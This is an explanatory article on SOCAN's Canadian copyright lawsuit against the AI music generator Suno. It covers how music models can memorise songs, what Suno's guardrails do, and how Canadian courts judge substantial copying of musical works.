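# SOCAN v. Suno: the Canadian copyright claim against an AI music platform

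## Who are SOCAN and Suno, and what was filed?

*SOCAN v. Suno* is a copyright lawsuit in the Federal Court of Canada over music generated by artificial intelligence (AI). The plaintiff is the Society of Composers, Authors and Music Publishers of Canada (SOCAN), a Toronto non-profit that collects royalties for songwriters and their publishers. The defendant is Suno Inc., an American start-up whose software turns a short written request into a finished track, usually with vocals.

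On 2 September 2026, SOCAN filed a 42-page statement of claim, the document that starts a Federal Court action and sets out what the plaintiff alleges and asks for. SOCAN alleges that Suno's platform generates tracks that replicate songs SOCAN represents, and that Suno streams those tracks to users in Canada and around the world without permission or payment. According to the press release in SOCAN Magazine, this infringes the performing rights in the songs. No court has ruled on these allegations.

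SOCAN wants money and court orders against further infringement. Its lawyers, Cassels Brock & Blackwell, have proposed a trial in Toronto. A defendant has 30 days to file a statement of defence, and ten more if it files notice that it intends to respond, according to BNN Bloomberg's *SOCAN sues Suno, alleges AI company copies Canadian music without paying creators* (2026). In the first week, Suno did not address the substance of the claim, and a spokesperson said only that the company was reviewing it (Mach, *Canadian music rights org sues AI music generator Suno for copyright infringement*, 2026).

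### SOCAN and its repertoire

SOCAN is a collective society, which licenses copyrights for many owners and pays them the royalties. Such societies exist because there are too many songwriters, and too many bars, radio stations and streaming services playing their songs, for each to negotiate with every other. Songwriters, composers and publishers who join SOCAN assign their performing rights to it. Businesses that play music pay SOCAN for the right to play all the music it represents (its repertoire), often at rates approved by the Copyright Board of Canada, a federal tribunal. SOCAN identifies who owns the music played and divides the money among them.

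Because of the assignment, the plaintiff is SOCAN rather than Joni Mitchell or Avril Lavigne, whose songs appear in the claim. SOCAN's press release refers to "SOCAN's performing rights in the underlying songs". SOCAN says it has over 200,000 members, while Mach gives more than 185,000, but the difference does not affect the case.

SOCAN's repertoire also includes songs by writers who are not its members. A songwriter in Munich, for example, will normally belong to GEMA, SOCAN's German counterpart, and will never have dealt with SOCAN. But the two societies can agree to represent each other's songs in their own countries. When a Halifax station plays the German song, SOCAN collects the Canadian fee and passes it to GEMA, which pays the writer. SOCAN has such agreements with more than 100 societies in some 195 territories, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Now Canada's SOCAN sues Suno,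 claiming it illegally copied hits*.

Counting its members' works and those covered by its foreign agreements, SOCAN describes its repertoire in the claim as "virtually all copyright-protected musical works in current use in Canada". This is SOCAN's own description, but it is plausible, because the only songwriters left out would be those who belong to no society or to one that has no agreement with SOCAN. Copyright also lasts long enough that age removes few songs from the repertoire. In *Can Songwriters Survive the Suno Tsunami?*, Strachan writes as an American songwriter who expects exclusive rights for life and for 70 years afterward, and Canada has had the same general term since the end of 2022. Mitchell's "Both Sides Now", from the 1960s, is still protected. The repertoire's breadth matters in the lawsuit because SOCAN asks for one order that would protect all of it, including songs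 it has not yet acquired.

Suno has no licence from SOCAN and has paid it no royalties, according to SOCAN's litigation page, *Innovation Must Respect Human Creativity*. Suno does have licensing agreements with the music companies Warner Music Group and BMG.

### One song and its several rights

"Life is a Highway", one of the songs in the claim, illustrates the copyright concepts the case depends on. Tom Cochrane, a Canadian singer-songwriter, wrote it and released it in 1991. Rascal Flatts, an American country group, recorded a cover in 2006.

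That makes one musical work and two sound recordings. The musical work is the melody, harmony and words that Cochrane wrote. Each sound recording is a particular performance of the song and has its own copyright, which a record label usually holds. When a Canadian station plays the Rascal Flatts version, a songwriter's royalty is due on Cochrane's song, even though he isn't the one singing.

The distinction matters for a music generator because a new track with Cochrane's melody and words uses the musical work, even if it copies no audio from either recording. A label that complains about its recordings may therefore have to argue about sampled or imitated sound, whereas SOCAN can point to the notes and lyrics, as it does in its claim with sheet music. Mach reports that the comparison for "Life is a Highway" is with the Rascal Flatts cover. The choice of recording is secondary for SOCAN,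 as long as the song is the same.

Lawyers sometimes divide a song into smaller parts. Allard School of Law's *So I Wrote A Song About Copyright…* (2025), a post on a University of British Columbia course blog, notes that songs usually have separate copyrights for their various aspects, then discusses the lyrics and melody separately. A generated track could in principle set a song's lyrics to a new tune, or keep the tune and replace the lyrics.

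Copyright in a musical work also covers more than one kind of use, and two of these concern Suno:

- The reproduction right is the right to make copies. Pressing a CD of "Life is a Highway" engages it, and so does copying the song onto a server as material for training an AI model.
- The performing right is the right to perform the song in public or communicate it to the public. A concert engages it, and so does a stream.

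Copying "Life is a Highway" into Suno's training data would raise a question about the reproduction right. If Suno's model later produced a track with the same melody and Suno streamed it to a listener in Winnipeg, the stream would raise a question about the performing right, which a court could answer differently.

SOCAN collects fees for both performance and reproduction. The day before it sued Suno, it announced that it had completed its purchase of the Canadian Musical Reproduction Rights Agency (CMRRA), which licenses music and collects royalties for rights holders. Later in September, SOCAN and CMRRA created the post of Chief Business Officer, Reproduction Rights. SOCAN alleges, however, that Suno infringed the performing right.

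### Suno as its users meet it

Suno started in 2022 and launched its service in 2023. The company is based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to *Canadian music group sues AI firm Suno for copyright infringement* (Hemmadi, 2026). People use the service through a web browser or a mobile app.

A user types a prompt, such as a genre, a mood and a subject, and Suno's model generates a track, which the case calls an "output". Users can also supply lyrics or upload audio for the model to work from. SOCAN calls the outputs "near-professional-quality" and says Suno generates them "essentially instantaneously".

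Hathout's *SOCAN sues generative AI music company Suno* describes the terms on Suno's website for its free and paid plans. Suno owns what free users generate, and those users may not exploit it commercially. Paying users get commercial rights. Suno warns users on both kinds of plan that the material may not qualify for copyright, because American law protects what a human creates and writing a prompt does not count as writing the song. Users do own any lyrics they wrote themselves.

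These terms apply only between Suno and its customers. They cannot give either of them rights in a song that somebody else owns, so a subscriber with full "commercial rights" to an output that copies "Life is a Highway" would still need permission to use Cochrane's song. The ownership clause for free users is awkward for Suno, because the company claims to own some of the kind of material that SOCAN complains about.

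Suno's platform has a public "Explore" page where anyone can search outputs, playlists, creators and genres. SOCAN says its examples are easy to find there, and that all 150 of the tracks it lists were publicly available on the platform. If Suno returned each track only to the user who asked for it, SOCAN would have a harder time showing that anything had reached the public.

Users can also remix existing songs into new versions. One of the listed tracks is titled "Sk8er Boi (K-pop remix) (Avril Lavigne cover)". SOCAN complains that Suno allows users to upload outputs to Spotify, Apple Music and YouTube, where they appear alongside human recordings.

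Earlier in 2026 Mikey Shulman, Suno's co-founder and chief executive, wrote on LinkedIn that the company had two million paying subscribers and US$300 million in annual revenue, and that more than 100 million people had used the service. SOCAN's claim repeats his subscriber and revenue figures, so it does not independently verify them. Hathout gives the US$300 million as annual *recurring* revenue, which normally means current subscription income projected over a year. For a fast-growing company, that can be much more than it earned in the past twelve months. Suno's latest funding round, in June 2026, valued it at US$5.4 billion.

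SOCAN also estimates that Suno generates seven million outputs a day. If that is right, Suno makes about 80 tracks a second, or some 2.5 billion a year, and the 150 on SOCAN's list amount to roughly two seconds of production. This ratio doesn't show whether Suno's model copies songs often or rarely, because SOCAN searched for matches and listed only a selection of those it found. BNN Bloomberg reports that SOCAN had identified hundreds. SOCAN calls the 150 "just the tip of the iceberg", but a hand-picked sample cannot show how many more matches exist.

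### What the suit is about

Several press accounts misdescribe the claim, and the most consequential error is to say that it is about training. Mach opens by writing that SOCAN sued Suno for using its members' music to train an AI model, and Hathout opens in much the same way. On its litigation page, SOCAN says the case "focuses on clear, documented examples of outputs" that are identical or substantially similar to songs in its repertoire. Music Business Worldwide, which gives the fullest account of the filing, contrasts the case with the earlier European lawsuits by GEMA and the Danish society Koda. It reports that those societies sued over the copying that trained Suno's model, while SOCAN is suing over the outputs and over streaming them to users in Canada. Singh (2026), writing for the legal press in *SOCAN sues AI music platform Suno over allegedly infringing music outputs*, reads the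 claim the same way.

SOCAN discusses training at length in its claim. It alleges that Suno built its model on "virtually all music files of reasonable quality" available online, at least hundreds of millions of files, and took them without permission. Suno says on its website that it trains on "publicly available music files and related metadata" from the open internet. SOCAN uses this history to help explain how a generator could produce a known song, and to support its argument that Suno knew what it was doing.

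SOCAN Magazine's press release names three acts for which SOCAN seeks to hold Suno liable: opening the platform to Canadian users, producing tracks that replicate SOCAN's songs and putting them online, and streaming those tracks. Later in the same article, Mach adds the uploads to other services and the remixes. Neither list includes training, as one would expect, since training a model on a song involves copying it, and copying falls under the reproduction right.

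SOCAN could win on everything it has filed, and the court might still not decide whether a company may train a model on Canadian songs without a licence. A finding in another case that training is lawful would not by itself excuse Suno for streaming a track that copies "Sk8er Boi". The claim may grow, since SOCAN says it expects other unauthorized outputs "and activities" to come to light and describes the listed outputs as only a subset of the activity it considers infringing.

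The other error is a miscount. *Canada's music rights defender sues AI song generator Suno* (2026), an article in the technology outlet BetaKit, says SOCAN accuses Suno of infringing the rights of more than 150 Canadian artists, but the number 150 refers to Suno's outputs. Those outputs draw on 137 songs, by Music Business Worldwide's count, so at least one song must have more than one Suno version on the list. The 137 is not a count of artists either, and counting artists is unhelpful anyway because the rights in the suit belong to the writing side of music. Rascal Flatts, for example, performed "Life is a Highway" but did not write it, so the band has no share in the performing right that SOCAN is asserting.

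Not all of the songs are Canadian. "S.O.S. d'un terrien en détresse", one of the five examples SOCAN has posted online for comparison, was sung by the French singer Daniel Balavoine. SOCAN can sue over foreign songs for the same reason that it can collect royalties when a Halifax station plays them. The difference between 150 and 137 also affects the amount claimed, because SOCAN's alternative claim for a fixed sum of damages is calculated per song, not per output.

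## How can a music generator reproduce an existing song?

Suno's model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. In a US court filing, Suno (2024) said that the network is "not a library of pre-existing content" and does not stitch samples together. Even if that is true, the network can generate the melody of an existing song, because training can leave enough information about the melody in the network's numbers to reproduce it.

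### From recordings to a new track

Suno has disclosed little about how its models work. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, Shulman said the company built in no music theory, not even the twelve notes of the Western scale. Its engineers modelled the sound wave itself, which a digital recording stores as 48,000 numbers a second. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, declined to give a reporter specifics about how the newest models work, according to Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models with help from Warner*. But published music models share a basic design, which Suno's probably follow in outline.

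At 48,000 numbers a second, a three-minute song is about 8.6 million numbers, too many for a model to generate one by one with a reasonable amount of computation. Most systems therefore compress the audio first, as Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans explain in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026). An encoder turns the sound into a much shorter sequence, and a decoder turns that sequence back into sound. In MusicGen, an open model from 2023, the encoder cuts each second of music into 50 slices and describes each slice with four tokens, each chosen from a table of 2,048 entries. The first token describes the slice roughly, and the other three correct that description. At 200 tokens a second, a three-minute song becomes 36,000 tokens. Other systems use latent vectors, which are lists of continuous numbers, instead of tokens.

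Developers pair the compressed audio with text so that users can later request music by describing it. Each song needs a description, such as "1990s country rock, male vocals", and a song with singing usually comes with its lyrics. Because descriptions are scarce, some developers use a language model to write them. Suno has said it combined its recordings with text descriptions from the open internet.

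To train a token model, the software gives it the opening of a real song together with the text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that came next in the song, and repeats this across the whole collection. To train a diffusion model, the other common type, the software adds random noise to the latent vectors of a real song, and the model learns to remove it.

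When a user enters a prompt, a token model picks tokens one at a time, each influenced by those before it. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and cleans up the whole passage in steps, guided by the prompt. The decoder then turns the result into audio. Some song generators use a language model to plan the song and a diffusion model to render the sound. Suno has not disclosed which method it uses, but either could lead to copying, because both kinds of training reward a model for reconstructing real songs. A model can improve at this by learning general patterns, such as how a country chorus tends to end, or by storing a particular song, which the basic training objective does not penalise.

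### What Suno has said about its training data

Suno made its best-known statement about its training data in that same filing, its answer of 1 August 2024 to the major record labels' lawsuit in Massachusetts. It said the data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, and that it had respected paywalls and passwords. It also conceded that the recordings "presumably" included some that the labels own.

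Suno says it trained on tens of millions of recordings. It repeated that figure in a new answer on 1 September 2026 and also admitted obtaining audio from YouTube with the downloading tool YT-DLP, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI* (2026). SOCAN puts the number in the hundreds of millions, but almost any collection of either size would contain a hit like "Sk8er Boi".

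In 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*, a hacker who breached Suno says the company scraped millions of songs and lyrics from sources including YouTube Music, Deezer and the lyrics site Genius. MusicRadar's *Suno scraped millions of songs from YouTube, Deezer and stock music libraries* adds that the source code from the breach dates from 2023 and 2024 and lists 2,013,545 clips from YouTube Music alone. If the hacker's account is accurate, Suno had what it needed to pair a song's exact words with its melody.

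### Why some songs come back

A model has memorised a song if it can generate a recognisable part of the song that the user did not supply. Copying a recording exactly, token for token, is very hard. Suppose a model uses 200 tokens for each second of audio, as MusicGen does, gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9 every time, and picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Its chance of reproducing one second of the recording exactly is 0.9^200, which is less than one in a billion. With a probability of 0.99 per token, the chance is about 13%. Copying a melody, which is the kind of copying SOCAN complains of, is much easier because a huge number of token sequences produce the same tune, sung by another voice or played on another guitar.

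A model is more likely to memorise a song that appears repeatedly in its training data, because each appearance adjusts the model towards it again. A famous song appears many times, as the album version, the remaster, live recordings and covers. Deleting duplicate files doesn't solve this, because a cover is a different file with the same melody. *Ghost in the Encoder* (Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues, 2026) cites research on image generators in which duplicates increased copying and very specific captions triggered it, but there is less direct evidence for music.

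Suno's filing discusses an example in which the labels pasted the full lyrics of "Johnny B. Goode" into Suno, along with a description of 1950s rock and roll. They said the output had the distinctive rhythm of the original chorus and the same melodic shape on "go Johnny, go, go". Suno answered that Spotify carries hundreds of recordings of the song, so the output could not prove that Universal's recording was in the training data. It added that these features belonged largely to the composition, which the labels did not appear to own. These are reasonable answers to a record label, but they don't help much against SOCAN, which doesn't need to identify a particular recording. Having hundreds of recordings of a song also gives a model more chances to learn its melody.

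The same test shows how lyrics can lead a model to reproduce a melody. "Upbeat country rock" fits thousands of training songs, so a model's predictions spread across all of them and the result is usually new. The full lyrics of "Life is a Highway" fit only recordings of that song, nearly all of which use Cochrane's tune, so a prompt containing those lyrics makes his tune the most likely continuation. SOCAN alleges that a user obtained a near-identical "Both Sides Now" by supplying only the lyrics. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) notes that lyrics alone have led other deployed generators to reproduce training songs.

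Some copies may come from a song the user uploaded rather than from what the model memorized in training. The model can follow an uploaded song's melody even if the song was never in the training data. The K-pop version of "Sk8er Boi" on SOCAN's list could have come from an upload or from memorization. Suno's records of the prompts and uploads behind the 150 tracks, if Suno has kept them, would show which.

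The most direct evidence that Suno's models memorise songs is a July 2026 ruling by a Munich court. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the court found that earlier versions had memorised six well-known works and reproduced them in response to relatively simple prompts. Suno did not dispute that the works were in its training data.

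### How often models copy

Researchers have measured copying in other music models, with results that depend heavily on the model, the prompt and the measure of similarity.

Vohra and colleagues tested ACE-Step 1.5, an open song generator, on 2,000 popular songs by 100 artists, giving it only each song's lyrics. CLEWS, a program that recognises different versions of the same composition, then ranked the 2,000 original recordings by similarity to each output. The right original was among the ten closest for 2.2% of outputs. When ACE-Step's own language model first wrote a description based on the lyrics, the figure rose to 5.5%. Chance would give 0.5%.

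These percentages don't measure how often the model copied songs, since the tenth-closest match out of 2,000 may be only faintly similar. ACE-Step's developers have not documented its training data either, so some of the songs may never have been in it. In informal listening, the researchers found that the outputs with descriptions were closer to the originals in music and structure, while the voice and instruments often differed, as they do in a cover version.

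The team also looked inside the model for signs that it recognised whose lyrics it had been given. A simple classifier using the model's internal processing of the lyrics named the right artist 34% of the time, compared with 8.5% for a classifier using only word frequencies and 1% by chance. The researchers had disguised artists' own names in the lyrics, so the model was evidently responding to more than names.

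Kim and colleagues found much less copying in MixAudio, a generator from the South Korean company Neutune, where most of them work. Neutune trained it on licensed music, and it makes separate instrumental parts from audio prompts, with no text or vocals. The team generated 994 parts, searched the training data for close matches with four similarity programs, and listened to the 171 parts that at least one program had flagged. They counted 32 as memorised, but in 31 of these the match was a second copy of the recording used as the prompt, so the model may have just followed its prompt. That leaves one clear case, or about 0.1% of the parts generated. As with lyrics, this copying depended on a very specific input. It recurred in all eight repeat runs with the original inputs, but in none of eight after the researchers removed the accompanying music.

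The result depended heavily on the similarity measure. Neutune's own program for recognising versions of a composition detected 29 of the 32 cases, while CLAP, a general-purpose measure of audio similarity, detected one. A test for matching tokens, modelled on the one MusicGen's developers used, detected none, so a developer who reports no copying on such a test may have missed most of it.

*YuE* (2025), a paper on another open song generator, uses a more suitable measure, ByteCover2, which compares melodies across whole songs. The model generated a counterpart to each of 1,200 training songs from the song's lyrics and a 30-second excerpt. The similarity scores were well below those of known cover versions, and the paper concludes that the model recombines patterns rather than memorising entire songs. But it reports a distribution of scores, not a count of copies. If every output was compared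 with every training song, as the paper's description suggests, there were 1.44 million pairs, and only 1,200 of them paired an output with its own original. In that case, a few dozen copies would barely have shown up, even in the top 1% of scores, which the paper examines.

None of these studies gives a copying rate for Suno. If Suno produces seven million outputs a day, as SOCAN estimates, even one copy per 100,000 outputs would mean 70 copies a day.

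### Suno's guardrails

*How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* (Shulman, 2026), published four weeks before SOCAN sued, describes the filters and training choices that Suno uses to prevent copying.

Suno says it chose to leave artist names out of the training metadata. Without those labels, the model is less able to connect the words "Avril Lavigne" with a voice or a style. But the songs remain in the training data, and the ACE-Step results suggest that lyrics can identify an artist without any name. Hathout reports that a group of American musicians disputes Suno's account in a proposed class action, where they allege that Suno trained its model "to index musicians by name".

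Suno also replaces artist names in prompts with descriptions of the music. *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (2025) notes that Suno forbids artist names in its style tags. These measures can stop a request for a song in the style of Joni Mitchell, but not a prompt that contains the lyrics of "Both Sides Now" and no artist's name.

For uploaded audio, Suno works with Audible Magic, a company that identifies recordings by their acoustic fingerprints. Suno was already scanning uploads for commercial recordings in 2024. This kind of scan should catch an upload of the Rascal Flatts version of "Life is a Highway", but it may miss a user singing the song into a phone, because that is a new recording.

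Entering a song's lyrics is the most direct way to make a music generator reproduce a melody it has memorised, and Suno works with the lyrics company Musixmatch to screen for this. The screening seems to be newer than Suno's filters on names and audio. Suno's 2024 filing listed those filters but none on lyrics, and its software had accepted the full text of "Johnny B. Goode". A lyric filter is less effective against altered or translated words, and it cannot catch an instrumental.

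Shulman did not describe any check of finished tracks against existing songs. He announced watermarks and fingerprints for outputs, but they are meant to show other platforms that a track came from Suno. Checking outputs for copying would be possible but laborious. Kim and colleagues set their programs to flag 5% of outputs from a control set, and about half of the outputs that the best program flagged in their audit were genuine copies. At seven million outputs a day, a 5% rate would flag 350,000 tracks daily. Suno could choose a stricter threshold, but it would then miss more copies.

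SOCAN alleges that the guardrails have not stopped the infringement, and it cites their late introduction as evidence that Suno knew of the problem. In 2024 Suno called its measures "highly effective" in ordinary use and said the labels had obtained their examples by misusing the tool. Suno spokesperson Rachel Racusen has said that reproductions of training data "should not happen", according to the trade blog AI Musicpreneur. If SOCAN's comparisons are right, at least 150 such tracks reached the platform. Their dates would help show which guardrails failed. A track from late August 2026 would be evidence against Suno's lyric filter, but one from 2024 would not, because Suno introduced the filter later.

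### The v6 model

On 9 September 2026, a week after SOCAN filed its claim, Suno launched new models, called v6, and said it would retire the old ones. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models in partnership with WMG, BMG* (2026) reports that Brody said Suno trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data, with none from Universal or Sony. The new data includes recordings that Warner selected and licensed, and Suno has begun adding music from BMG and from artists with the distributor Believe.

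Suno also used what it calls user data. It generates two versions of each song and records which one the user prefers, and it says the data consists of these preferences, not uploaded audio. Preferences contain no melodies, but if Suno had trained v6 on older generated tracks, any copied tunes in them could have carried over. Its terms of service allow such training, but it has not said that it did this. Universal and Sony have since sued over v6, arguing that Suno found a roundabout way to train it on unlicensed music, as Campbell reports in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026).

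A model cannot memorise a song that is absent from its training data, so v6 may reproduce fewer songs than earlier models. But it can still memorise a song from SOCAN's repertoire if it is trained on a licensed Warner recording of that song. Users can also build new tracks from audio and video, as Shulman explains in *Introducing v6* (2026), so screening uploads remains important. The tracks on SOCAN's list are older than v6, and retiring the models that made them does not in itself remove them from the platform.

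## Are the listed tracks copies of the songs in law?

SOCAN alleges that each of the 150 outputs on its list contains all or a substantial part of a song it represents. Taking part of a song can infringe copyright if the part is substantial, which depends on its qualitative importance and not only its length. If SOCAN's transcriptions are accurate, the outputs easily meet that standard for the songs it has documented most fully. The rest of the list is harder to assess because SOCAN has posted audio or prepared scores for only a few of the 137 songs.

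### SOCAN's evidence

SOCAN has posted audio of five Suno outputs on its litigation page, each below a video of the original song. The originals are the songs by Cochrane, Lavigne and Balavoine, K.Maro's "Femme Like U", and "Passing Out in America" by the Ontario band Alexisonfire. Sarah Rieger of BetaKit describes the Suno clips as "nearly note-for-note and word-for-word replicas". Rieger is a journalist, not an expert, but anyone can make the same comparison online. Nickelback's "Photograph", another song BNN Bloomberg names, is not among the five.

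For a few songs, SOCAN also put sheet music in its statement of claim. According to Music Business Worldwide, the original is on the upper stave and the Suno track on the lower, with exact matches in melody and harmony marked in red. This is more useful to a judge than audio because it separates the tune from the singer and the production, but it depends on how the Suno track was transcribed. A singer may slide into a note or sing slightly behind the beat, and a transcriber who has the original at hand may be tempted to write whichever version matches it. Suno can hire a musicologist to produce a different transcription.

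### What SOCAN has to prove

SOCAN must show that it owns the performing right in each song, that Suno's model or its user had access to the song, that the resemblance results from copying, and that the copied material is a substantial part of the song.

Ownership is probably the easiest of these, though it may take a lot of paperwork. For instance, Lavigne wrote "Sk8er Boi" with the production team the Matrix, so SOCAN may hold her share through her membership and the other writers' shares through agreements with foreign societies.

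The best evidence of copying would be direct, such as a log showing that a user had uploaded the song. Without it, a plaintiff can rely on similarity together with evidence of access or some other connection between the works, as the intellectual property blog IPKat (2019) explains. The law firm note Bereskin & Parr's *Seal of Approval from Federal Court of Appeal in Jewelry Design Case* calls the required link a "causal connection", which a court can infer from the similarity and the access. The copying does not have to be intentional. Suno would struggle to deny access to a hit song, given what it has said about its training data.

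The strength of the inference depends on what matches, and Sookman (2014), a Canadian lawyer's post about an English case, gives a sensible way to weigh it. Strikingly original similarities count for much more than commonplace ones, which count for little. The defendant can answer with evidence that it created its work independently, and the stronger the plaintiff's case, the better that evidence has to be. A human songwriter might show early drafts or testify to never having heard the song. Suno would have to show that the song was in neither the training data nor the user's input, which its own statements make difficult. English decisions don't bind Canadian courts, but this reasoning fits the Canadian test.

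The leading case on the last element is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Cinar Corp. v. Robinson* (2013). Claude Robinson spent years developing a children's television series about a castaway, inspired by *Robinson Crusoe*, and gave a copy of his work to two executives of the production company Cinar. In 1995 he saw *Robinson Sucroë* on television. Its hero, like his own, had a beard, glasses and a straw hat. But many of Robinson's supporting characters were animals, while those in *Sucroë* were mostly human, and only *Sucroë* had pirates.

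In Cinar v. Robinson, the Supreme Court held that a judge should consider the copied features together and decide whether they represent a substantial portion of the skill and judgment in the plaintiff's work. It rejected the argument by Cinar and its co-defendants that the trial judge should first have removed everything unprotected from Robinson's work, such as ideas and stock elements of children's television, and compared only what was left. Copying need not be literal to infringe, but taking a trivial "particle" is not enough.

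Whether the copied part is substantial is judged against the plaintiff's work, not the defendant's. A ten-minute Suno track that contains one chorus from "Life is a Highway" could therefore infringe even though the chorus is a small part of the track. The same principle covers performance. Crowne and Tiwana (2014) point out in *Supreme Court of Canada rules on substantial copying* that the Copyright Act gives the owner the sole right to perform "any substantial part" of a work in public, as well as to reproduce it.

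Suno may prefer a more recent case about jewellery. Pyrrha, which made jewellery from wax seals, sued a competitor over nine designs. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that the designs were original but that the competitor had not taken a substantial part of the skill and judgment in them. Pyrrha had no claim to the idea of wax-seal jewellery or to an old casting method, so the comparison depended on details such as the borders, oxidation and polishing. Canadian Lawyer's *Degree of originality lower in 'relatively simple' copyrighted work* reports the court's principle that infringing a simpler work requires more exact copying.

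Suno could use this ruling to argue that a judge should disregard a song's stock chords and rhythms before comparing it with an output. SOCAN could reply, citing *Cinar*, that the judge must consider the melody, harmony and words together. The two approaches overlap, because the court in the jewellery case also looked at the original details in combination with the rest of each piece. The choice between them could decide a borderline case but would make little difference for a track that is nearly identical to the song.

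### "Both Sides Now"

SOCAN says a user gave Suno only the lyrics of "Both Sides Now" and got back a track "virtually identical" to Mitchell's song in melody, harmony and words.

The matching words are poor evidence that the model copied anything from its training data, because the user supplied them. Some of the rhythm may also follow from the words, since two composers who separately set the same line work with the same syllables and natural stresses and may choose similar rhythms. But the words don't determine the pitches. If the red notes in SOCAN's score follow Mitchell's melody through whole verses, and the user supplied no audio, the most likely explanation is that the model had memorised the tune.

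The lyrics still count when a judge decides whether the track contains a substantial part of the song. Typing in Mitchell's words does not make them the user's own, and a listener hears them together with her melody. Even if a judge ignored the lyrics, a complete melody would be a substantial part of almost any song. The user's role matters more to the separate question of who is legally responsible for the output.

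Suno has already faced very similar evidence in Germany. The law firm CMS's case summary, *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), reports that GEMA's prompts contained the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, but no instructions about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. Suno argued that copyright did not protect the songs, that they were unrecognisable in the outputs, and that the outputs came mainly from GEMA's prompts. The Munich court, applying German law, largely ruled for GEMA. Suno could make the same arguments in Canada, but the first two would be hard to sustain for "Both Sides Now" if SOCAN's score is accurate.

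SOCAN will need to prove what the user entered. A finished track is weak evidence of that, and Suno's records would be better. It would also help to know who the user was, because a track generated by someone working for SOCAN would show what the model can do but little about what Suno's ordinary customers ask for.

### "Sk8er Boi"

The "Sk8er Boi" track has a different arrangement and some different words. SOCAN says it is "virtually identical" to Lavigne's song except that some lyrics were replaced by "their Korean equivalents", which SOCAN's score spells out phonetically.

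These changes are unlikely to help Suno. *Curiosity Killed the Copycat*, a commentary on *Cinar* by the law firm Goodmans, notes that a defendant cannot escape liability by adding new features to a work that otherwise infringes. K-pop production is such a feature if the melody is still Lavigne's. Bennett Jones' *Copyright in Compilations AI Generated Music and Playlists Under Canadian Law* explains that copyright includes the exclusive right to make translations and adaptations, so translating the lyrics doesn't avoid the problem either. If the Korean words were unrelated to the original lyrics, SOCAN would have to rely more on the tune and the remaining English lines.

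The words "Avril Lavigne cover" in the track's title are strong evidence that whoever named it knew the song. They don't establish what was in the prompt, since a user could have added the title later. In a blog post that Hathout quotes, Suno says it has never allowed prompts for specific artists or copyrighted songs. If the user asked for "Sk8er Boi" by name, either Suno's filter failed or the user found a way around it.

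If the melody came from an upload instead, SOCAN would have direct evidence of copying. But the track would be much weaker evidence that Suno's model had memorised anything, and the user would have played a larger part in making the copy.

Calling the track a cover is no defence, because a cover still uses the musical work, however completely the performer has rearranged it.

### "Life is a Highway"

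In its claim, SOCAN compares a Suno track with the Rascal Flatts version of "Life is a Highway" and calls the two "virtually identical", according to Mach. On its website, SOCAN uses Cochrane's own recording for the comparison.

The choice of recording can affect the evidence. A cover band may add a guitar introduction, a vocal harmony or a small change to the tune. If a Suno track resembled the cover only in those additions, it would not reproduce anything Cochrane wrote, and SOCAN would need to find the substantial part elsewhere. SOCAN can avoid this problem by relying on the melody and lyrics that both recordings share.

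The additions could also help SOCAN prove copying. If a detail found only in the Rascal Flatts version also appeared in Suno's track, that would be strong evidence that the band's recording was in the training data or that a user had uploaded it. Mapmakers used to put invented streets on their maps, and a rival map that showed the same street had almost certainly been copied.

SOCAN's case for this song is stronger the less the user supplied. Matching lyrics would be very hard to explain except by copying if the user asked only for an upbeat road song. If the user typed in the full lyrics, the matching words again prove little about the model, and the melody becomes the main evidence.

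### Could the matches be coincidence?

Hundreds of pop songs use the same four chords in the same order, and country choruses often rise in pitch and then settle on the home note. A model that has learned these patterns will produce short passages that match existing songs, just as human songwriters do. The red marks for harmony in SOCAN's scores therefore deserve less weight than those for melody, and a few matching notes deserve very little.

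A long match is much less likely than a short one to occur by chance. If musical convention leaves a songwriter, or a model, with three equally likely choices for each note, the chance of matching a given eight-note phrase is one in 3^8, or one in 6,561. If Suno makes seven million outputs a day, as SOCAN estimates, about a thousand of them would match that phrase at any particular point in the track. For 40 notes, roughly a verse, the chance is one in 3^40, and a match would occur about once in five billion years. These figures exaggerate the difference, because real melodies repeat themselves and some notes are more predictable than others. But the difference is still large enough that a judge could dismiss a shared phrase as chance and find a shared verse very persuasive evidence of copying.

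The lyrics make coincidence even less plausible. If musical convention explained the match with "Both Sides Now", the model should be no more likely to produce Mitchell's tune with her lyrics than with others. An expert could test this by generating a few hundred tracks from her lyrics and a few hundred from new lyrics with the same rhythm. If her melody appeared only in the first group, convention would not explain it. Suno has retired the older models, so this test will be harder to run unless the company has kept copies of them.

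### Why a style or a voice is not enough

The Supreme Court reaffirmed in *Cinar* that copyright protects the expression of ideas and not the ideas themselves. In music, "a reflective folk ballad with acoustic guitar" is an idea that anyone may use, while Mitchell's melody and words are expression. If Suno generated a new ballad that reminded every listener of her early albums, SOCAN could not claim it as one of her songs.

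A voice is not part of a musical work either, so a Suno track can copy Mitchell's song without sounding like her, or closely imitate her singing without copying any song. A group of American musicians is suing Suno over that kind of vocal imitation, on different legal grounds.

The boundary between style and expression is less clear than these examples suggest, because *Cinar* also covers non-literal copying. An output might follow a song's structure, its chord sequence and the rise and fall of its melody without repeating a full phrase. Each feature might be ordinary, but the combination could be recognisably from that song. SOCAN could argue that the cumulative effect matters, and Suno could answer that its model copied only a style. A judge would have to decide how much of the songwriter's skill and judgment the output reproduced. In *Cinar* the Supreme Court said that appeal courts should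 generally defer to the trial judge on this question, so a borderline ruling may be hard to overturn.

Expert testimony would help in such a case. The role of experts was one of the issues in *Cinar* (Sookman, 2013). The trial judge heard four experts, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument that the judge had relied on inadmissible expert evidence. In SOCAN's case, musicologists would probably testify for both sides about how distinctive a melody is and which of its features are common in the genre.

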